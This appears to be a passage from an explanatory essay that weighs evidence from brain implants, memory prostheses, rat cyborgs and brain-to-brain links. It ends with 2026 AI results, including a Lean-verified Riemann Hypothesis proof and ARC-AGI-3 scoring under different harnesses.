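$$w=u(x)+a(y_{\text{past}})+\varepsilon,\qquad \text{the cell fires if } w\ge\theta$$

- $x$ is the recent firing of the CA3 cells, and $u(x)$ is its combined effect on the CA1 cell.
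- $a(y_{\text{past}})$ is the after-effect of the CA1 cell's own earlier firing.
- $\varepsilon$ is random noise.
- $\theta$ is the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 5, the input from CA3 contributes 6, the cell's recent firing subtracts 2, and there is no noise. The total is 4, so the model predicts that the cell stays silent. If the input rises to 8, the total is 6 and the cell fires. The computer uses the recordings to estimate $u$, $a$ and the threshold separately for each CA1 cell.

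The drug that Berger and colleagues used, dizocilpine, blocks NMDA receptors, so its effect is roughly the opposite of adding NR2B. *Memory Prosthesis*, a 2019 review, puts the drugged rats' success rate at under 50 per cent without the device and over 90 per cent with it. Guessing between two levers gives 50 per cent, so on these figures the rats did no better than chance without the device. Their recovery shows that the device can replace a signal the brain has lost. The evidence of enhancement is that the device also improved performance in rats that had not received the drug.

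The rat did most of the task itself. It had already learned the rule, and it noticed the lever and made the choice. The device reproduced one step in the process, using recordings of the same rat doing the same task. It only had to transmit whether the first lever was on the left or the right, which is a single bit of information. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the device could help the rat remember something new, such as where it found food that morning, because nobody had recorded the activity in CA3 and CA1 that corresponds to that memory.

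A later experiment delivered patterns from trained "donor" rats to rats that were new to the task. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* reports that the receivers did better and describes this as a transfer of memory. The pulses may only have given the receivers a usable hint about which lever to press. Under either interpretation, the receivers improved at the donors' task, and a useful signal for left and right did not teach them anything about other problems.

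### From rats to monkeys and patients

The same research group next tried the method on four rhesus macaques. The monkeys saw an icon on a screen and, after a delay, had to pick it out from others by its shape or position. The device helped them store the memory, whereas stimulation in earlier work had helped monkeys when they were choosing an answer.

Discover's *Augmenting Memory With A Neuroprosthesis* called the result impressive but asked whether it depended on the task being so artificial and repetitive, and whether the device would help a monkey "in the wild". This objection is serious because when a monkey does nearly the same thing hundreds of times, the computer can learn what the monkey's brain activity looks like on successful trials and reproduce it on later ones. Most things worth remembering happen once, so there are no earlier successes to copy.

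Human trials followed in patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate their seizures. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, reported the first success. Patients saw an image and later had to pick it out from several others. Stimulation based on each patient's brain activity improved short-term memory for the images by 37 per cent and performance on a later recognition test by 35 per cent.

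Any electrical stimulation might make a patient more alert, so the model's patterns need to be compared with other stimulation. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a review from August 2026, reports that they worked significantly better than random pulses of the same strength and frequency. It also reports that the model accurately predicted CA1 activity from CA3 activity in eight patients. Together these results are good evidence that the pattern itself makes a difference. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* extended the approach to patients with a history of head impacts or brain injury.

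A more recent trial by Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) had mixed results. It used fixed stimulation patterns for different kinds of image, such as animals or buildings. A fixed pattern would be more practical because it could help with new images of the same kind. Memory changed significantly in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and image category, improving in roughly 15 per cent and worsening in 7 per cent. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, memory changed in about 38 per cent of combinations, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

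So the method seems to help most where memory is weakest, as expected of a treatment. The 37 per cent improvement was relative to the patients' own performance without stimulation, and may still leave someone below the average healthy person. None of the trials showed a patient remembering more than healthy people can. *Advances in neuroprostheses* also notes that researchers still do not fully understand how human memory works, which makes it hard to design a device for memory in general.

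### Rats that a computer steers through mazes

In *Intelligence-Augmented Rat Cyborgs in Maze Solving*, Yu, Pan and colleagues (2016) tried to combine a rat's abilities with a computer's. They implanted electrodes in six rats. Pulses in one brain area worked as a reward, and pulses in two others made a rat feel as if something had touched its left or right whiskers. The rats had learned to turn in response.

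Each rat first solved 14 mazes alone, once each. Each maze had 100 cells, with water in the far corner as a reward and peanut butter there as a scent to follow. At least four days after solving a maze alone, the rat ran it again with help. A camera above the maze tracked the rat while a computer worked out which passages were dead ends, whether the rat was going in circles, and what the shortest route was. The computer displayed its advice on a screen, and a human expert sent the turn signals.

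On average across the six rats, the help had these effects:

| | Rat alone | Rat with help | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | 116 | 71 | 78 |
| Different cells visited | 60 | 52 | 61 |

With the computer's help, the rats took 38 per cent fewer steps than they did alone, and their average time fell by 45 per cent. Five of the six rats improved reliably on steps and four on time. The assisted rats did not take reliably fewer steps than the computer alone, which solved the mazes in simulation, but all six visited fewer cells than it did.

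The combination appeared to beat both the rats and the computer on one measure, but the comparison with the computer was uneven. The rats could smell the peanut butter, while the computer's method mostly followed the walls and didn't use scent. It apparently also didn't use the fact that the target was always in the same corner. A program that was biased towards that corner might have visited fewer cells and been harder to beat.

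The rats might also have remembered the mazes from the first time, so Yu and colleagues ran two more experiments. In one, two rats solved five new mazes with help first and then alone. In the other, the rats solved five mazes alone and then, with help, solved mirror images of them. The help reduced the number of steps in every maze, which is convincing evidence that memory did not explain the gain. (The two rats were the ones that had improved most in the main experiment, so the size of the effect may not be typical.)

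The first of these experiments also shows that the computer found the route, while the rat did the walking and smelling and made some of the choices. The rats had already been through each maze with the computer's help, yet they took more steps when they ran it alone. If the help had made them better at mazes, or even taught them these particular mazes well, some of the benefit should have lasted. Yu and colleagues argue that the expert added no intelligence, because the computer's rules determined which signal to send. That is reasonable, but the system still could not run without a person watching the screen.

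Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Maze learning by a hybrid brain-computer system*, went further and blocked the rats' vision and whisker sensation. With the computer's help, the rats still learned the maze unusually well. Because the rats had lost these senses but kept the computer, it is even more likely that the computer was responsible, rather than any improvement in the rats' own ability to find their way.

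### Rats with a sense of infrared

In 2013, Eric Thomson and colleagues at Duke University gave rats an infrared sense, which neither rats nor people naturally have. They connected an infrared detector on each rat's head to the part of its brain that handles touch. When the detector picked up infrared light, the brain received electrical pulses, and the rats learned to use them to find the source.

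Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017), in *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, studied how quickly rats learned this. When the signals went to the touch area, rats needed about four days to learn to choose the right one of four infrared sources. When the signals went to the visual area, rats that had already learned a similar task with visible light typically managed it on the first day. Rats without that earlier training did not have this advantage.

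The rats showed transfer when they applied a rule they had learned with visible light to signals they had never received before. They already had this ability, and the detector gave them a new kind of signal to use it on without improving it. It is remarkable that an adult brain can make sense of an entirely new kind of input, and this is probably the most interesting finding in these experiments for anyone designing implants.

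The rats could also detect infrared light, which unaided people can't, but this is little evidence of how well the rats think about what they detect. Dogs can likewise smell things that people can't. A person with an infrared camera could do the same task, so the rats' advantage disappears once people have comparable equipment.

### Rats with linked brains

Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues, in *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information* (2013), sent signals from one rat's brain to another's. The first rat, the "encoder", saw a light above one of two levers and pressed that lever. A computer counted the spikes from a sample of cells in the encoder's motor cortex, compared the count with a typical one, and turned the difference into a number of electrical pulses. The second rat, the "decoder", received those pulses in its motor cortex. It had already learned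 that many pulses meant the right lever and a single pulse meant the left. If it chose correctly, both rats got a reward.

The three encoders pressed the correct lever 96 per cent of the time, and the four decoders 64 per cent. In a second task, two encoders used their whiskers to judge whether an opening was wide or narrow. They were right 96 per cent of the time, and five decoders were right 62 per cent of the time. The result was the same when the encoder was in Brazil and the decoder in North Carolina. When the researchers unplugged the stimulation cable, the decoders did no better than chance, so the signal must have helped them.

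The link carried very little information, however. If both kinds of error are equally common, the information a two-way choice conveys, in bits, is:

$$I=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the proportion of correct choices. A rat that is always right conveys 1 bit per choice, and one that guesses conveys none. At 96 per cent, each of the encoder's choices conveyed about 0.75 bits about the light. At 64 per cent, each of the decoder's choices conveyed about 0.06 bits, so more than nine tenths of the information was lost between the two rats. Some sessions were also weak evidence on their own. In a session of average length (48 trials), a rat would need about 65 per cent correct to beat guessing by the usual statistical standard, and some sessions were at 60 per cent. The repeated results and the unplugging test are much stronger evidence.

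The encoder solved the task, the computer passed on a rough summary of its answer, and the decoder tried to read it. The pair therefore found the correct lever less often than the encoder did alone. Pais-Vieira and colleagues stress that the rats adapted to each other. For example, the encoder's brain signals became clearer after the decoder made a mistake. This may well interest researchers who study cooperation, but it did not make the pair better at the task than the encoder alone.

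They also suggest that a network of brains might one day solve problems that no ordinary computer can solve even in principle. Nothing in the results supports this, because a short program told which light was on would choose better than the decoder did. A 2021 review, *Direct Communication Between Brains*, notes that even the more complex applications of such links transfer only binary information.

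*Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues, 2015) describes the next step, a network of four rats called a "Brainet". These networks sorted signals into classes, processed simple images, and stored and retrieved information about touch. They did as well as single rats or better, an advance on the linked pair. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015), monkeys jointly controlled a virtual arm, and the group's performance improved as the animals learned to work together.

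The most quoted result was a weather forecast. One rat received information about temperature changes, two others received information about air pressure, and the network predicted changes in the chance of rain with 41 per cent accuracy, HEXUS reported. This was well above chance, but the rats knew nothing about the weather. The researchers translated the readings into electrical pulses and decided which forecast each brain response would represent. Much of the network's apparent breadth across tasks came from the people who worked out how to express each problem in pulses.

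### Breadth and margin

| Experiment | Tasks tested | Size of gain | Baseline | Transfer tested? | Comparison with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR2B mice | At least six kinds of memory | Fear memory stronger for at least 10 days; objects remembered for days | Ordinary littermates | Across memory tasks only | None |
| NR2B rats | Three memory tasks | About 0.9 to 1.9 standard deviations where they led | Ordinary littermates | Across memory tasks only | None |
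| Hippocampal implant, rats | One lever task | From under 50% to over 90% correct with the memory-blocking drug | Rats without the device | No | None |
| Hippocampal implant, patients | Memory for images | 35–37% in 2018; mixed in 2024 | Patients without stimulation | Only to later recognition of the images | None with healthy people |
| Steered rats | Mazes | 38% fewer steps | Same rats alone; a computer | No; gain absent without help | None |
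| Infrared sense | Finding an infrared source | A new ability, learned in one to four days | Rats without the detector | Yes, from visible light to infrared | None; unaided people can't see infrared |
| Linked pairs | Two tasks with two choices | 62–64% correct, against 50% by guessing | Guessing | No | None |
| Linked groups | Several, including forecasting | 41% of forecasts correct | Chance; single rats | No | None |

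The genetic change comes closest to a general gain. The altered animals did better on tests involving objects, places, other animals and unpleasant events, and this range supports the claim that their memory improved. Better memory could plausibly help with untested tasks too, but no such effect has been observed. People had similar hopes that memory training would improve human reasoning, but the results haven't clearly shown that it does.

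None of the experiments compared the rats with people, and in most cases the result is easy to guess. An adult would solve the rats' mazes at a glance from the camera's position, and a rat that the implant made perfect at the lever task would only match an attentive child. A rat could outperform people only on a task that people don't already do perfectly, such as remembering thousands of hiding places after a single visit. Nobody has reported an enhanced rat doing anything like this.

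## Cursor control and other brain–computer interfaces

People with brain implants can do many of the same tasks as people without them, so researchers can make the human comparison that the rat experiments lack. For cursor control, the natural comparison is with someone using a mouse. Some of the people behind these devices hope to do much more than match a mouse user. Olson reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (2026) that Elon Musk presents Neuralink's implants as a way for people to keep pace with superintelligent AI.

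### From brain signals to a moving cursor

Someone who can't move an arm can usually still try to move it, and the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, becomes active when they do. A long series of academic trials called BrainGate uses this activity to control computers. Two of its studies, Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, and Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe the process in detail:

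1. Electrodes in the motor cortex pick up the activity of nearby nerve cells. Pandarinath and colleagues used arrays of 96 electrodes in the area that controls the hand.
2. A computer counts spikes, the brief electrical pulses that nerve cells produce when they fire. Card and colleagues count one whenever the voltage crosses a threshold of 4.5 times the electrode's usual signal level, and add up the counts over intervals of 10 to 20 milliseconds.
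3. A decoder turns the counts into a speed and direction for the cursor. A second decoder detects clicks, which two of the 2017 participants made by trying to squeeze the hand they weren't using to steer.
4. Calibration tells the decoder what the counts mean. The cursor first moves by itself while the person tries to move along with it, and the computer works out how the counts relate to the movement. The person then takes control, and the computer refines the decoder on the assumption that they were always aiming for the target.
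5. The person watches the cursor and corrects its course, as anyone does with a mouse.

For movement in one direction, a simple decoder looks like this:

$$v_t=a\,v_{t-1}+\sum_i w_i\,(n_i-b_i)$$

- $v_t$ is the cursor's new speed to the right and $v_{t-1}$ its speed a moment earlier.
- $a$ is a number below 1 that carries over part of the old speed, which keeps the movement smooth.
- $n_i$ is the latest spike count on electrode $i$ and $b_i$ is its usual count.
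- $w_i$ is the weight that calibration has given the electrode.

Suppose the cursor is moving right at 10 units and $a$ is 0.8, so 8 units carry over. One electrode has a weight of 2 and records 5 spikes instead of the usual 3, which adds 4. Another has a weight of −1 and records 3 spikes instead of the usual 4, which adds 1. The new speed is 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 units.

*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and brain implants, compares this process to repairing a broken wire between intention and action. The comparison is a good one, although the implant's decoder needs regular calibration. T15, a man with the motor neurone disease ALS who took part in Card and colleagues' study, spent an average of 17 minutes a day calibrating his cursor until a better decoder reduced this to 9.

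### Bits per second

Researchers often measure cursor control with a grid of squares. The computer highlights one square at random, and the person selects it by clicking or by holding the cursor still on it. Every other square also responds, so mistakes are possible. The score is the *bit rate*:

$$B=\frac{\log_2(N-1)\times(C-W)}{t}$$

$N$ is the number of squares, $C$ and $W$ are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and $t$ is the time in seconds. The formula uses $N-1$ because it models the grid as a keyboard with one key reserved for deleting. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one because the person would have to use another selection to delete it.

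With 36 squares, each correct selection counts as log₂ 35, or about 5.13 bits. If someone makes 30 correct and 2 wrong selections in 60 seconds, subtracting the wrong ones from the correct ones leaves 28. The bit rate is 28 × 5.13 ÷ 60, or about 2.4 bits per second. Someone who is wrong half the time scores zero at any speed.

| Who | Bits per second | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|
| Four BrainGate participants, 2015, while typing freely | 0.19–0.93 | Academic trial |
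| Three BrainGate participants, 2017, 36 squares | 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 | Academic trial |
| The fastest of those three, 81 squares | 4.2 | Academic trial |
| T15, 2026, 196 squares | 2.9 | Academic trial |
| Several Neuralink participants, 2026 | 8–10, with some reports of more | The company |
| Average mouse user | 8–10 | Press report on Neuralink |

The best 2015 participant reached about a tenth of a mouse user's speed, and the best academic result here reached roughly half. By Neuralink's figures, some of its participants have matched or slightly exceeded mouse users. The academic studies did not test able-bodied mouse users on the same grid, so both the claim of parity and the human baseline rest on figures that independent researchers have not yet checked.

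Scores from different grids are also hard to compare. T15 scored 2.9 bits per second with 196 small squares but only 1.7 with 36 large ones. T15 made about 23 net selections a minute on the first grid and 20 on the second, so most of the difference arises because the formula gives more bits per selection when the grid has more squares. A company could therefore raise its score somewhat through its choice of grid.

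T15 also did the same tests with a camera that tracked his eyes, which is cheaper than an implant and needs no surgery. The eye tracker was faster with the large squares, at 2.6 bits per second against the implant's 1.7, but much slower with the small ones, at 0.8 against 2.9. The implant is therefore much better for the small buttons of an ordinary computer.

Two of the 2017 participants had also taken part in the 2015 study, and their rates rose from 0.93 to 2.2 and from 0.64 to 1.4. The later study had a better decoder, and Pandarinath and colleagues think practice is unlikely to explain the improvement. The earlier test also required people to think of what to write, which may explain part of the difference, but this effect seems too small to account for a doubling. The new decoder probably recovered more of a usable signal that the participants were already producing.

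### Typing, handwriting and speech

Most people who use these devices want to communicate, so words per minute is a more practical measure. In 2017 the three participants copied text by clicking on letters at 2.7, 6.3 and 7.8 words per minute. For one of them, an on-screen keyboard with common letters placed close together was 1.3 times as fast as the usual layout, so a score can easily rise without any change in the person or the implant.

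Changing the imagined movement can help even more. Regalado's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* describes Dennis DeGray, who is paralysed from the neck down. He typed about 8 words per minute with a cursor, but reached 18 when he imagined writing letters by hand on lined paper. Different letters involve quite different movements, so a computer can tell them apart without waiting for a cursor to move across a screen.

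Decoding speech is faster still. The person tries to speak, and the computer estimates every 80 milliseconds which of the 39 basic sounds of English they are attempting. Language models then choose the most likely words. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* reports that an earlier trial by Willett and colleagues reached 62 words per minute, with nearly one word in four wrong. T15 is slightly slower, at 56 words per minute, but his latest decoder got 99.2 per cent of words right in tests where he read sentences from a screen.

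| Method | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Clicking on letters, three participants | 2.7–7.8 |
| Imagined handwriting, one participant | 18 |
| Attempted speech, T15 at home | 56 |
| Able-bodied people typing on a smartphone | 12–19 |
| Able-bodied touch typists | 40–60 |
| Ordinary speech | 90–170 |

The able-bodied figures come from studies that Pandarinath and colleagues cite. Regalado says DeGray's 18 words per minute is about half the speed of an average person texting, which would put average texting at about 36 words per minute. DeGray's handwriting is therefore either as fast as ordinary texting or half as fast, depending on which estimate of texting speed is used.

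T15's results in everyday use are less clear-cut than his test scores. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences at home as completely correct and another 26 per cent as mostly correct, and he corrected 13 per cent himself. A language model fills in the words, so the mistakes can read fluently. One sentence that he rated mostly correct was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Even so, the device has made a great difference to his life. His alternatives were a head-controlled mouse and people who could interpret his speech, and both gave him fewer than 7 words per minute. Over nearly two years he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job.

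### When software helps with the aiming

The language model already does some of T15's work for him, and AI can give similar help with a cursor. In 2025 engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, combined a brain–computer interface with an AI "copilot" (UCLA Samueli, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025). The participants wore sensors on the scalp, so they didn't need surgery. One program decoded the movement the person intended, and the copilot inferred the target and helped the cursor or a robotic arm reach it.

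According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot helped healthy participants hit targets at 2.1 times their previous rate, and one paralysed participant at 3.9 times. The paralysed participant also used the robotic arm to pick up and place blocks, succeeding 93 per cent of the time with the copilot, but could not do the task without it.

Suppose the screen shows eight possible targets. A noisy brain signal may be too poor to steer a cursor onto a small target but good enough to show which of the eight the person is heading for. The copilot can then finish the movement. Without the signal, it would have to guess and would be right one time in eight. Together they can do what neither could do alone, which matters a great deal to someone who couldn't otherwise move the blocks. But the improvement is in the steering, and the person still contributes the same choice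 among eight targets.

With a copilot, the bit rate can also overstate what the person conveys. If someone opens an email and the software correctly predicts that they will click "Reply", the click still counts as the full 5 bits, even though the software could have made it unaided. Pandarinath and colleagues similarly left out word prediction because they wanted to measure the implant by itself. The grid avoids this problem only if the copilot has no information about which square comes next.

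### Bostrom's case against implants

Faster output could still be a step towards a mind that is part human and part machine. Bostrom's argument that implants are unlikely to get there has four premises:

1. Implants are risky, so a healthy person would need a very large benefit to accept one.
2. People can get most of the possible benefits more safely by using their eyes and hands with a computer outside the body.
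3. The brain's own processing limits how fast people think and learn, so a faster supply of data would make little difference.
4. Improving that processing would mean upgrading almost the whole brain. A device that could do this would be a human-level AI, which has no need of a human skull.

The first premise is true at present. Regalado reports that Jaimie Henderson, the surgeon who implanted DeGray's electrodes, puts the chance of infection at 3 to 5 per cent and finds it unclear what an able-bodied person would gain. Bostrom also cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with implants that stimulate structures deep in the brain did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency and memory. The study is weaker evidence about cursor implants, which record near the surface. The risks may fall as the technology improves. Even if they still deterred nearly everyone, a few volunteers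 would be enough to produce a superintelligence if the method worked.

Bostrom supports the second premise by pointing out that the retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and that a large part of the brain is already adapted to interpreting them. One reader replied that this concerns only input, and that people output just a few bits per second. The mouse figures support this reply, so an implant has more room to improve output than input.

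Another reader gave the example of a chess player working with a computer. Entering a move by hand takes a few seconds, while an implant might send the idea to the computer and return an evaluation almost at once. This would probably save little time. Choosing one of 32 legal moves conveys 5 bits, which a mouse user can send in about half a second. A faster connection helps most when someone already knows exactly what they want to say, but the player may have spent ten minutes deciding which move to consider.

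### Ten bits per second

The third premise has some support from an estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister. According to a summary by Paradromics, a brain-implant company, they estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while human behaviour runs at only about 10.

Typing illustrates where a figure like 10 bits per second comes from. A very fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. Each character of English conveys only about 1 bit, because a reader could often guess the next letter, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. By the same calculation, ordinary speech at 90 to 170 words per minute conveys about 8 to 14 bits per second, and T15's speech implant conveys about 5.

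This calculation also makes the grid scores look less impressive. The fastest 2017 participant scored 3.7 bits per second on the grid but typed 39 characters per minute, or only about 0.65 bits per second of English. The grid's targets are random, so each selection counts for over 5 bits, while most letters in a sentence are easy to predict, so they carry less information.

Paradromics objects that the estimate leaves out much of what people do. Speaking even a simple sentence requires coordinating over 100 muscles, and a transcript leaves out tone, timing and facial expression. The objection is reasonable, though the company has an interest in showing that people need a faster connection. The right estimate depends on whether one counts only the words or also how someone says them.

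A harder problem is that the estimate measures behaviour, and people can think a great deal without acting. The chess player thinks for ten minutes to produce 5 bits. A low output rate therefore doesn't prove that the thinking behind it is equally slow, but it does suggest that the connection seldom limits people, because a mouse or a voice can already carry about as much as they usually have to say. In another post, Paradromics accepts much the same conclusion for any rate below 100 bits per second, and suggests that our thinking may be the best thing to replace in that case.

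Input has a similar limit. John Donoghue, a founder of BrainGate, doubts that implants will give people superpowers. He asked Regalado whether he had ever listened to a podcast at four times its normal speed. The ear can deliver the sound, but most listeners can't follow it.

### Whether the experiments have been too cautious

None of the devices behind this evidence was built to improve thinking. In a forum discussion of ways to raise human intelligence, one commenter argued that experiments in people have been extremely conservative. Researchers have tried to repair movement and the senses, which are the best-understood functions of the brain and among the least relevant to intelligence. On this view, the modest results reflect medicine's caution and don't establish what the technology could do.

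The commenter is largely right about this. A cursor implant in the motor cortex would produce much the same results whether or not some other implant could make people cleverer. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so cursor results are weak evidence for or against enhancement. There may also be few direct tests of enhancement to come. Another commenter, on Tsvi's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, says that neuroscientists avoid work that looks like enhancement and keep to medical research, which is politically safer.

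Tsvi, who also writes as tsvibt, accepts that the experiments have been cautious but doubts brain–computer interfaces for other reasons, and in his overview he dismisses them as "weaksauce". His basic objection is that nobody knows what the computer should compute. Programmers can connect a calculator or a search engine to a brain, but they don't know how to write code that would make the brain better at hard, creative problems.

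He is more hopeful about devices that connect parts of the brain to one another. *Prosthetic connectivity* (tsvibt, 2022) suggests that extra links between areas involved in abstract thinking might raise intelligence. Long-distance wiring takes up about half of the human brain, compared with roughly a tenth of a rodent's, and it uses a lot of energy, so it presumably evolved because it was useful. This proposal also avoids Bostrom's fourth premise, because if existing brain tissue could learn to use the new connections, engineers would not have to build a replacement for most of the brain.

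But the number of connections is a serious obstacle. Tsvibt guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. One advocate of enhancement research puts the number at a few hundred million, because a device should communicate with the brain as fully as parts of the brain communicate with each other. Such a device would need fibre-optic cables, an external power supply and probably a cooling system that runs fluid in and out of the skull, and the advocate doubts that regulators would approve it.

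Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. That number would have to double about 10 times to reach a million and about 18 times to reach 300 million. According to tsvibt, current electrodes kill more nerve cells than they record from, so those doublings would require a different kind of electrode.

Both targets are guesses, and a smaller number might be enough for a more limited purpose. Burke Rosen and Eric Halgren have estimated that only about 6,200 nerve fibres run between a typical pair of areas on the same side of the human cortex, so a few thousand artificial links could be a large addition to one pair. Whether the brain would use them is unknown, and an experiment on a single pair seems a more realistic way to find out than waiting for an implant with a million connections.

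### Restored abilities, faster output and better thinking

The evidence that implants restore an ability is very strong. Once T15 no longer needed a researcher present, he chose his implant over other equipment on 364 of 397 days. This is only one person, his implant connects to the computer through wires that pass through his scalp, and carers need about 20 minutes to set it up each day. But there is no serious doubt that he has regained abilities he had lost to his illness.

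It is less certain whether implant users can outperform other people at pointing. Independent researchers would have to test implant users and practised mouse users on the same grid. An implant user could plausibly win, since a hand and a mouse have weight and take time to start and stop. For the same reason, a win would be weak evidence about the person's mind. A score of 12 bits per second against a mouse user's 10 would be a 20 per cent advantage on one task, and a lighter mouse might reduce it.

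None of the trials described here tested whether an implant improved anyone's thinking. A simple test could be misleading, because a paralysed person who can answer faster will score higher on any timed exam. Researchers could avoid this by comparing the implant with an eye tracker and allowing enough time to enter every answer with either device. Higher scores with the implant, on several kinds of problem that nobody had practised, would be the first good evidence that a brain–computer interface can improve thinking.

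## AI systems in 2026: how many tasks, and by what margin

Developers routinely test general AI systems on several kinds of problem that require thinking, which nobody has done with a brain implant. The strongest of these systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and which companies then train to reason, write software and use tools. A single model can draft a contract, find a bug and try to prove a theorem, so the breadth of its abilities is a serious question, as it never was for the rats. The leading models in late 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini 4.

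### Mathematics, from known answers to the Riemann Hypothesis

The most impressive single result is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 claim about where a certain function equals zero. The hypothesis implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026, having developed it with an internal version of Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, the proof-checking program.

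Volunteers checked Alpöge's proof within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Very little doubt remains about the result, although the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it.

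Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the problem was extremely hard. It is less clear how much of the claimed proof is Claude's work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof depends on a technique from calculus, which doesn't work with whole numbers. By his own account, Alpöge replaced the technique with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many of them the proof needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out.

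Claude and Alpöge together went beyond what anyone had done, but nobody has tried the same problem with either one alone. International Business Times also mentions a rival human proof that appeared at the same time. If that proof is correct, people would have solved the problem without Claude at about the same time, and the margin would be much smaller than 160 years of failure suggests.

A single success also gives no success rate. To measure one, testers have to choose a set of problems in advance and count the failures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this with 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved 2 of them within a fixed budget. Since all 68 were unsolved, even 2 is an advance on the human record. But it is only 3 per cent of the set, and some Erdős problems have had far less attention than others. AI might have solved more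 with a larger budget.

Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4 gives a very different impression. It consists of research-level problems whose answers are already known, so that a computer can mark them. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. (The correction mattered, because Epoch's update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.)

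Each of these problems had an author who knew the answer, so a perfect score shows that a model can match each specialist on their own problem. It can't show that the model is better. But few mathematicians, if any, could solve problems from so many branches of mathematics, so Astra is probably ahead of any one person on the set as a whole. The Erdős set has no such limit, because a system could keep improving for a long time before it ran out of problems.

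In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said that results without them could contain errors. No mathematician writes hundreds of papers at once, so the margin in quantity is very large. Quality is harder to judge, because a Lean proof doesn't show that a theorem was worth proving, and mathematicians will need a long time to read all the manuscripts. Some of the other AI results that Genewein and colleagues list are also unconfirmed, including "candidate" refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that no fast general method can solve certain logic puzzles.

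### Puzzle games without instructions

Developers train their models heavily on mathematics. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tries to test what models can do with something new. Its benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out what the moves do and what the goal is, and then reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 25 of the games are public and 110 are private. The private games are harder and deliberately different, so practice on the public ones should be of limited help.

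When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, which the software condenses when it gets long.

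OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning.

The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and it would be strange to take that memory away between moves. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. Neither harness gives the model advice about the games. This matters because an earlier harness, which researchers wrote around a few public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. That gain was narrow, and much of the credit for it belongs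 to the researchers.

Whether 99.9 per cent means "as good as people" or "far better than people" depends on the scoring. For each level a model completes, the score is:

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

- $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline.
- $a$ is the number of actions the model took.

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. The paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both cap the score for a level at 115 per cent, but the formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent. Later levels in a game count for more, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100 per cent.

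A model that matches the human baseline's number of actions on every level scores 100 per cent, while one that takes half as many scores 115 per cent on each level. Each game's score is capped at 100 per cent, however, so both models get the same total. The total therefore can't show that a model played better than humans, however large its advantage.

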